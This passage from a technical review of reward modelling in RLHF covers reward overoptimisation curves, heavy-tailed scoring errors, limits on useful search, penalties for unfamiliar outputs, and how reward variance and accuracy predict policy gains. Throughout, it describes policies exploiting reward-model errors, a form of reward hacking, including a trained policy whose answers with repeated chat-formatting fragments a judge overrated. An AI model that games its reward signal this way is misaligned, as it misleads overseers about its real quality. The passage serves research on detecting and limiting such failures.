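The construction makes extremely high scores slightly more common. Suppose the starting policy exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a new policy does so with probability $10/t$ but otherwise behaves the same. Outputs scoring above $t$ then contribute at least 10 to the new policy's average score, whatever the value of $t$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the new policy produces these outputs 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.15. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it produces them once in 100,000 outputs, and the KL divergence is 0.0003. If the starting policy's scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

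If errors cause the extreme scores, the policy gets a very high average score while its true reward barely changes. The drift penalty doesn't prevent this, because the policy has drifted very little. But training might never find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think both the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow. Limiting the range of scores prevents the problem, but it creates a new error where extreme outcomes matter, as in trading shares.

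They prove a more encouraging result for errors that are independent of the true reward and not heavy-tailed, such as normally distributed noise. If the true reward is also not heavy-tailed and has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the average true reward without limit.

Independence is essential here, because errors can average zero at every level of true reward and still make higher-scoring outputs worse on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with true rewards between −1 and 1 receive normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs receive exact scores. The reward model ranks about 70% of random pairs correctly. Outputs that score above 1 have an average true reward of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34. Most outputs that score above 3 have true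 rewards between −1 and 1 and large errors, because outputs with true rewards above 3 are much rarer.

In this example, the average true reward approaches 1 at extremely high scores. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but outputs with true reward nearest 1 need the smallest error to reach a very high score. If the noise were independent and normal, a model with the same 70% accuracy would keep producing gains in true reward indefinitely, so accuracy on random pairs cannot distinguish the two cases.

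Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two small open reward models and found mostly light tails. They then searched for word sequences that one of these models would score very highly. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about those models, but the search covered a tiny share of possible texts, and light-tailed scores don't show that errors are independent of true reward.

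### Overoptimisation curves

In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues saw labellers' approval rise and then fall as they relaxed the drift penalty. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for the second stage, when the reward model's score keeps rising while true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the whole curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs.

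They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the true reward $R$, measured from its starting level:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{policy gradient}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model ($\beta$ is not the penalty strength). The $\alpha$ term describes the initial gain, and the $\beta$ term the later loss. In the first formula, true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. This formula was fitted to results for $n$ up to 1,000 and predicted results up to 60,000 well.

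Since the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, true reward can decline slowly. If it peaked at $n = 64$, it would not return to its starting level until $n$ reached about 900,000. But in the rare-flaw example, almost all of the gain disappears between $n = 64$ and $n = 256$, so a smooth curve fitted to small searches may not reveal a rare but serious error.

Independent normal noise cannot explain the falling part of the curve, because with such noise true reward always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which fits this explanation. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through size or through data, but the results only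 weakly supported this.

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The policy-gradient formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for one exact formula.

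Wen and colleagues found that accuracy doesn't determine the shape of the curve. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward while selecting outputs with the others. With one model as the true reward, best-of-$n$ selection up to $n = 1{,}280$ caused almost no decline in true reward. With another, true reward declined for nearly every reward model used for selection, including some with accuracies similar to those in the first case.

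### How much search the data can support

More training comparisons should allow a longer search, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much longer. In their theory, outputs have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that has learned from $M$ comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy can gain at most

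$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit has two parts. The first comes from the drift alone and applies even to a perfect reward model. For example, best-of-16 selection has a KL divergence of at most 1.84, which limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations, and a perfect model achieves 1.77. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, and the policy has learned nothing about the rest. Once $K$ exceeds this second term, more drift brings no guaranteed gain but still exposes the policy to the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL limit in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

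To test the theory, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then selected from up to 8,192 outputs for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward along each curve. Across model sizes, selection methods and levels of label noise, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95–99% of the variation in these peaks.

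This form implies strongly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, and doubling the data from there would add less than 3%. The exact form is less certain, because $\log M$ fitted nearly as well in most tests and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so part of the improvement may come from a wider range of prompts.

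The theory treats the rewards of different outputs as unrelated, except that $p$ allows for overlap between prompts. Real reward models generalise between similar outputs, which can reduce the number of comparisons they need but can also extend a mistaken rule to outputs that nobody has compared.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

If the worst errors occur on unusual outputs, a selection method could distrust high scores for outputs that look unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call this pessimism. They subtract a measure of unfamiliarity $u(x,y)$ from each score:

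$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y)$$

A small network is trained to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. It predicts that activity less accurately for unusual responses, so its prediction error serves as the measure of unfamiliarity, $u$. The training requires prompts and sampled responses, but no labels.

They tested the method on problems with known answers. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 responses to each problem. They trained the unfamiliarity measure only on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but also applied it to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard).

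| Problems | Score alone: best result, then result at $n = 512$ | Familiarity alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Pessimism greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best, which suggests that the reward model gave little useful guidance there. Some of pessimism's benefit may come from formatting, since the paper's main example of a wrong response with a very high score lacked the fixed final-answer format that the system prompt asked for.

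Yu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that limits how far the whole distribution of selected responses can move. The earlier method also prevented the decline, but it seldom beat ordinary best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$, because it held back good unusual responses along with bad ones. Their method penalises individual responses, which is more precise, but it can still reject a response that is unusual because it is better than the rest. It also does not protect against errors on familiar-looking outputs, such as padded answers the policy already writes fairly often.

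### Why true reward can rise and then fall

A simple example shows how overoptimisation can happen without noise or rare outputs. A robot starts by dividing its time equally between idling, cleaning and repairing.

| Activity | True reward per hour | Reward model's score per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idling | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaning | 1 | 2 |
| Repairing | 2 | 1 |

Training first replaces idling, the lowest-scoring activity, with cleaning, the highest-scoring one. This raises the average true reward from 1 to 1.33. Once the robot no longer idles, the only way to raise the score is to replace repairing with cleaning. This raises the score from 1.67 to 2 but lowers the average true reward back to 1.

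*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of this pattern. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. In a small environment, the possible policies form a solid with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy in the reward model's direction until it reaches a side, and then it has to move along that side.

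If the angle between the reward model's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, training raises true reward at first. When the policy hits the first side (in the robot example, the set of policies that never idle), its path bends and may start to lower true reward. Each further side bends the path again, and the score rises more slowly each time, so true reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

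The same picture leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the two directions is at most $\theta$. They should stop when the score gained per unit of change in the policy falls below

$$\sin(\theta) \times \text{the length of the reward model's direction}$$

Neither the angle nor the length depends on any part of the reward that no policy can affect. For the robot, the angle is 60 degrees and the length is 1.41, so the threshold is 1.22. Replacing idling with cleaning gains 1.41 per unit of change, which is above the threshold, but replacing repairing with cleaning gains only 0.71. The rule therefore stops training as soon as the robot no longer idles, which is where true reward is highest on this path.

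In experiments on small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards, true reward declined at some point in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

The main difficulty is knowing the angle. If the robot's designers wrongly believed it was below 30 degrees, the rule would let training continue past the peak. Held-out accuracy doesn't provide the angle, since it doesn't measure how much better one output is than another. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements or from knowledge of how the reward was learned. Applying the rule also requires knowing how often the policy takes each action in each state, which would take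 a lot of computation to estimate for a language model.

### Can penalties and fresh labels keep accuracy relevant?

Developers can reply that they limit the search. A drift penalty keeps the policy close to the outputs on which they measured accuracy, and they can measure it again with fresh labels when the policy drifts. This reply is sound for light optimisation. Best-of-4 selection makes no output more than four times as common, and Stiennon and colleagues' labelers preferred the lightly optimised summaries.

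Under stronger optimisation, a penalty mainly limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, policies at the same KL divergence from the initial policy had the same true reward, including those trained without a penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds, developers still have to choose when to stop, and they can't use the reward model's own score to decide because it keeps rising.

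Fresh labels can do more, because optimisation makes hidden flaws easier to find. In the rare-flaw example, about one in 1,000 outputs from the starting policy would be flawed, compared with about 62 in 1,000 chosen by best-of-64 selection. Labelers who recognised the flaw could then provide enough comparisons to correct the reward model.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by supposing that developers split training into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single stage. Their formula also implies that four stages, each run to its own peak, would achieve four times the gain of one. Gains can't keep growing this way for something like a summary, whose quality has a limit, and the researchers expect the pattern to break down when the stages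 become too short.

According to the formula, new labels don't reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which is part of $\alpha$. They also don't correct mistakes that labelers keep making, such as preferring a confident tone to a correct answer. Gao and colleagues could not observe such mistakes, because their labels came from the same model that defined the true reward.

Updating the reward model without new human labels is cheaper but gives weaker protection. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called R2M that gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity and updates a small part of the reward model throughout training. For each prompt, R2M treats the policy's highest-scoring output as chosen and its lowest-scoring output as rejected.

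Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. Compared with the same training algorithm and a fixed reward model, the method also raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 21.9% to 24.8% for the smaller policy and from 28.4% to 34.5% for the larger one.

These gains show that the policy's internal activity contains useful information, but the accuracy test used existing responses rather than new ones from the trained policies. R2M also takes its training labels from the reward model's own scores, so if a flawed output received the highest score, R2M would label it as chosen and train the reward model to prefer it even more strongly.

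## How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Policy-gradient training can make little progress even when the reward model ranks every output correctly. Each update depends on score differences between outputs that the policy produces. If those outputs all get nearly the same score, each update barely changes the policy.

### Reward variance

Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the outputs a given policy is likely to produce. For a prompt $x$ on which the policy's average score is $V$, it is

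$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - V)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The second form is half the average squared gap between the scores of two independent samples.

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and two reward models always score correct answers above wrong ones, so both are 100% accurate. The first scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, which gives a reward variance of 0.16. The second scores them 0.51 and 0.50, which gives a variance of 0.000016.

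The effect on training is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has one adjustable number, or logit, for each output. Raising an output's logit makes it more probable relative to the others. The average score changes with the logit $\theta_y$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

These rates form the gradient, which sets the size of the update. Its squared length is the sum of $\pi(y)^2 (r(y)-V)^2$ over all outputs. Since no probability exceeds 1, this is at most the sum of $\pi(y)(r(y)-V)^2$, which is the reward variance. The gradient's length is therefore at most the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.4 for the first reward model and 0.004 for the second. With exact gradients and no drift penalty, the second takes 100 times as long to bring the policy to any given share of correct answers.

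Multiplying the second model's scores by 100 would fix this example, but it may not help in practice. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that real training estimates the gradient from samples. When the gradient is small, noise can dominate the estimate, and larger scores amplify the noise too. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results. Multiplying the scores by 100 also has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the drift penalty by 100. Comparing the variances of different reward models therefore makes sense only after putting their scores on a common scale.

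### Three theorems about training time

Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training for any policy that, like a language model, writes one token at a time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is calculated from the reward model used in training, but the improvement can be in any reward, including the true one. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time needed for that improvement ten times longer. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the gradient is small at the start of training and also grows slowly. Both are needed because a gradient that started small could still grow quickly once training began.

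The bound shows how training time scales but can't be used to predict the training time of a real model. The constant $C$ shrinks with the square of the maximum output length, so the guaranteed minimum training time is very short for long outputs. $C$ also shrinks if the network becomes more sensitive to changes in its parameters during training. For tabular policies, the exponent is −1/2, which matches the example above.

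The second theorem compares two reward models for a tabular policy with $N$ possible outputs. For any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount, while training with another, whose accuracy is at most $2/N$ (0.2% for 1,000 outputs), does so quickly. The accurate model ranks every output correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. The inaccurate model gives one good output a high score and all the others much lower scores, in the wrong order. If the drift penalty is weak, training with the inaccurate model takes time at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the good output's starting probability.

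Nobody would build this inaccurate model, since it requires knowing a good output in advance. The theorem's general version matters more in practice. It covers almost any two accuracy values and shows that, at nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate models can still be good guides. For best-of-$n$ selection, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

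According to the third theorem, the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. Suppose a mathematics question has two good answers, a written proof and a computer check, and one policy produces the proof 20% of the time and the check 0.01% of the time. Under this policy, a reward model that scores the proof 1 and everything else −1 has a variance of 0.64, while one that scores the check 1 and everything else −1 has a variance of 0.0004. For a policy with the two probabilities swapped, the variances are also swapped and the other reward model is the better choice, so a leaderboard that ranks reward models without considering the policy cannot be right for both. The theorem compares starting policies with the same average true reward, so the difference does not come from one policy being better.

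### A perfectly accurate model that came fifth of six

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the true reward. With it they relabeled comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers, and trained five reward models on the results. The five differed in how many prompts had answer pairs sampled from the starting policy (on-policy pairs) instead of UltraFeedback's own answers. They made a sixth reward model by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order.

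They put all the scores on a common scale, then trained policies for six passes over a separate set of prompts, with three runs for each reward model. The last column of the table ranks the reward models by true gain after one pass, in the only order that fits the paper's published rank correlations.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Place by true gain |
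| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

Four less accurate models produced faster gains than the perfectly accurate one. Even the unsqueezed true reward, with a variance of 0.256, did worse in the first couple of passes than one of the learned models. But higher variance alone was not enough to produce faster gains. The model trained with no on-policy pairs had almost three times the variance of the squeezed one and still came last.

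The correlations after one pass show the same pattern.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in its own score | Correlation with gain in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Variance almost completely determined how fast a policy raised the score it was trained on. Predicting the gain in true reward also required knowing the reward model's accuracy, since a higher score is only useful if the true reward rises too.

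These correlations come from only six models, one of which, the squeezed model, Razin and colleagues designed to be extreme. They note that including it helps explain why accuracy often has a negative correlation, and that the relationship could differ for other sets of models. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, so the results from those five can't be used to tell which of the two mattered. The experimental evidence that variance is a separate factor therefore comes mainly from the squeezed model. The researchers found similar results with a smaller policy, a different stand-in for the true reward and another way of rescaling scores.

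They also trained several policies with four public reward models, whose *RewardBench* scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model varied from policy to policy, as the third theorem predicts. The model with the lowest *RewardBench* score gave rewards with the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

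These results cover only the first six passes of training, although developers often stop after a few passes to avoid overoptimisation. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer with a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner than it did under direct training on the true reward, and sometimes fell. More accurate models also usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy, so a developer with enough computing time might prefer the slow, accurate model. The true reward was simulated, so the experiment does not show how human judgements of the policies would have changed.

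How to raise variance without losing accuracy remains an open question. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave larger gaps between chosen and rejected outputs. They also suggest that combining several models could reduce the risk that all likely outputs get similar scores.

### Errors that harm, errors that help

An accurate reward model can slow training when variance is low. Shang, Strauss and colleagues found that it can also do so when variance starts high but collapses later. Their April 2026 paper, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classifies scoring errors by their effect on how fast policy-gradient training raises the true reward.

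| Error | Usual effect | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | harmful | training moves towards the bad output |
| A bad output that is more likely than the best one gets a middling score | harmful | the policy can stall on the bad output |
| An output gets a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average | harmless, unless it is the best output | training generally doesn't make it more likely |
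| A very unlikely output gets a wrong score | harmless for a limited time | each output's effect on the update is proportional to its probability |
| A mediocre output that is more likely than the best one gets a low score | can be helpful | the policy does not stall on the mediocre output |

The theorem behind the fourth row covers only a limited amount of training, so it does not conflict with the rare flaw that ruins best-of-$n$ selection. It requires the output to be rare at the start, and the required rarity grows exponentially with training time. An output that is harmless early on can still dominate if training continues.

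### The mediocre-output trap

The last row of the table describes a reward model that does better than the true reward because it contains an error. In Shang and colleagues' example, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If there are only three outputs, with the invented starting probabilities below, the average true reward is 0.10.

| Output | True reward | Starting probability | Reward minus average | Push on its logit |
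| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 1 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Bad | −1 | 39% | −1.10 | −0.43 |

The gradient on each logit is the output's probability times its reward advantage over the average. The best output has the larger advantage, but the mediocre one is 60 times as likely, so its gradient is 47 times as large. Training on the true reward therefore makes the mediocre output more likely and both others less likely. The best output's probability falls from 1% to about 0.03%, while the mediocre output's rises above 99.9%.

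At that point almost every sample is the mediocre output, so the rewards barely differ and the policy has little to learn from. It takes about 17,000 units of training time to reach the point where it gives the best output 90% of the time. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output −1, the policy reaches 90% in about 40 units, because only the best output then scores above average and so only its logit rises.

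Initial reward variance is a misleading predictor of training speed here. It is 0.77 for the true reward and only 0.04 for the faulty reward model, because the faulty model gives 99% of the policy's outputs the same score. Shang and colleagues make the same point about their theorem. Training on the true reward is slow because the variance collapses during training, so a developer who measured it only at the start would miss the problem.

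The true reward is still the better choice when the training run must be short or when an average of 0.8 is good enough. A policy trained on the true reward passes an average of 0.7 within seven units of training, while one trained on the faulty reward model is below 0.1 even after 20 units.

The delay grows as the best output becomes rarer. If that output starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, training with the faulty model takes about eight times as long, but training on the true reward takes about 100 times as long. Shang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two times can be arbitrarily large.

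The calculation assumes that raising one output's logit doesn't directly change the others, which is rarely true of a neural network. If the network represents the best and mediocre outputs as similar, making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and the trap may disappear. In that case, a low score for the mediocre output can even keep the policy from reaching the best one. If the network represents the two outputs as opposed, the trap is worse than in the example.

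Shang and colleagues also looked for the trap in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. But in some cases with one easy and one hard instruction, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting probabilities don't fully predict which reward will work.

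### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues propose a variant of accuracy that ignores mistakes their theory classes as probably harmless. Harm-aware accuracy counts a test example as correct if

$$\max_k\, r(x, y_k^-) \;<\; \max\big\{\, r(x, y^+),\ \bar V(x) \,\big\}$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred output, $y_1^-, y_2^-, \ldots$ are the rejected ones and $\bar V(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt, estimated from samples. A mistake therefore counts only if some rejected output also scores at least as high as the policy's average.

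Suppose the policy's average reward is 0.5, and the reward model gives 0.1 to the preferred output and 0.3 to the rejected one. The ranking is wrong, but the example counts as correct because training would generally make neither output more likely. If the rejected output scored 0.7, the example would count as wrong. This measure can be too lenient. If the preferred output were the best available, a score of 0.1 would steer the policy away from it. The measure could also become uninformative when the policy is much better than the test outputs, since most rejected outputs would then score below the policy's average.

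To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually gave a gain closer to that of the best reward model than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. A further variant that gave more weight to outputs the policy was likely to produce was not consistently better.

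All the correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance, so no single setting shows that the new measure predicts well. The evidence for it is that it usually did better across several settings. Both kinds of accuracy were much less predictive when measured on *RewardBench 2* instead of on the training prompts. Shang and colleagues suspect that public test sets omit many relevant prompts and outputs, and that rankings contain too little information about the true reward.

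### A judge that gave almost everything full marks

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) shows a similar loss of variance in a more practical setting. Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained policies to answer science questions. Each question had its own list of criteria, and a judge estimated whether an answer met each one. The reward was the weighted average of these estimates.

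Most of the judges were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Xie and colleagues tested the judges on a fixed bank of answers, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the correct labels. They scored them by macro-F1, which averages performance on met and unmet criteria and is 1 for a perfect judge. They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each judge, and GPT-4o scored the results. The policy scored 0.232 before training.

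| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed bank | Trained policy's score | Spread of rewards within a group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 | – |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.032 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 | – |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.0005 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.102 |

The 8-billion-parameter probe did best on the fixed bank but produced the worst policy. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, in this case four. In the groups that Xie and colleagues examined, the 8-billion-parameter probe scored every answer above 0.95, with an average of 1.000 and a within-group standard deviation of 0.0005. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe's spread was about 60 times as large. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probe's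 rewards varied too little for the algorithm to compare answers usefully.

Spread alone doesn't explain the results, because the judge that wrote out its verdicts had the widest spread but trained a lower-scoring policy than the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. The judge's low score on the fixed bank is a likely reason. That fits Razin and colleagues' finding that variance and accuracy together predict more than either alone.

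The evidence is thin, however. For each judge, the spreads come from eight groups and the comparison reports one training run. The researchers also trained with a probe fitted on a separate, smaller set of labels, so its accuracy on the fixed bank may have differed somewhat.

Xie and colleagues measured the spread at step 800, when they also evaluated the policies, which leaves another explanation open. The 8-billion-parameter probe may have started with a useful spread and lost it as the policy learned to write answers that the probe overrated. That would make this a case of overoptimisation as well as low variance. One of that policy's answers contained repeated fragments of chat formatting, and GPT-4o gave it zero. Standard GRPO also divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, which would enlarge even tiny differences, so the policy may have been learning from noise rather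 than barely changing. Measuring the spread from the first steps of training onwards would help to separate these explanations.

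## How well accuracy has forecast policy performance

A more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. Several groups have measured the accuracy of a set of reward models, optimised the same policy with each one, and checked how closely accuracy tracked the performance of the resulting policies. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy predicts performance perfectly, and 0 that it is no help. The published correlations range from 0.87 down to roughly zero.

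### What the studies did

Wen and colleagues simulated the whole process, using each of their ten reward models in turn as the true reward. They scored each policy by its improvement as a share of the improvement from optimising the true reward directly. Malik and colleagues judged policies on standard benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other skills. They tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 selection and 17 with PPO.

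Frick and colleagues trained policies using nine well-known reward models and had people judge the results. Each reward model scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and another became the rejected one, and the researchers trained a policy on these pairs with DPO. They then put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

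Three studies cover narrower uses. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell what a particular user wants. Each question comes with that user's criteria, which the chosen answer follows and the rejected one deliberately avoids. *PRMB* (2026) covers counselling conversations and judges reward models by how closely the replies they select resemble counsellors'. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (*The Right Kind of Wrong*, 2026) trained a robot arm with five reward models that estimate progress on a task from video, then counted how often the arm succeeded.

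Two studies from 2024 were more negative. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, used reward models saved at different points in training, and reported that moderately accurate ones produced the best policies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* examined DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. With these methods, the trained policy $\pi$ implies a reward of its own. Up to a constant for each prompt, an output's implicit reward is

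$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The reward for an output is high if training made that output more likely. The reward's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen output has the higher reward.

| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Stand-in for true reward | Correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-16 | seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
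| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | nine benchmarks | 0.72 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | best-of-$n$ | each reward model in turn | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | each reward model in turn | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | human votes | 0.71 |
| *PRMB* | 9 | best-of-$n$ | similarity to counsellors' replies | 0.70 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | best-of-16 | language model with the user's criteria | 0.26 |
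| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | language model with the user's criteria | 0.37 |
| Thiruvenkadam and colleagues | 5 | reinforcement learning on a robot arm | success at the task | loose |
| Chen and colleagues | a series of checkpoints | PPO | three other reward models | moderate accuracy did best |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | implicit rewards, 21 settings per method | DPO, IPO, SLiC | GPT-4's preferences | little or none |

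The figures from Wen and colleagues, *PRMB*, and Ma and colleagues are Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models. The 0.72 and 0.71 were calculated from the published scores. The robot study used two related measures of ranking quality instead of pairwise accuracy. The count of nine models for *PRMB* was derived from its published p-value.

Most of these samples are small, so chance explains some of the disagreement. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. With six, a random ordering would match or beat a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time, and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues nevertheless call accuracy on their test a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. The narrow confidence intervals they cite for each model's accuracy reflect the number of test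 pairs, but the correlation is calculated from only six models.

### Wide and narrow ranges of quality

The PPO results of Malik and colleagues show how much a correlation depends on which reward models a study includes. Their starting policy, a version of the language model Tulu 3, averaged 54.1 on the nine benchmarks. In the table, "related" reward models are those built on Tulu 3 and trained at least partly on the kind of prompts used for PPO.

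| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine strong, related | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak, related | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu 3 but trained on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

The correlation between accuracy and policy performance is 0.72 across all 17 models, but it falls to 0.21 without the weakest model, one of several deliberately trained on reversed labels. The correlation is 0.88 among the 12 related models and −0.26 among the nine strong ones.

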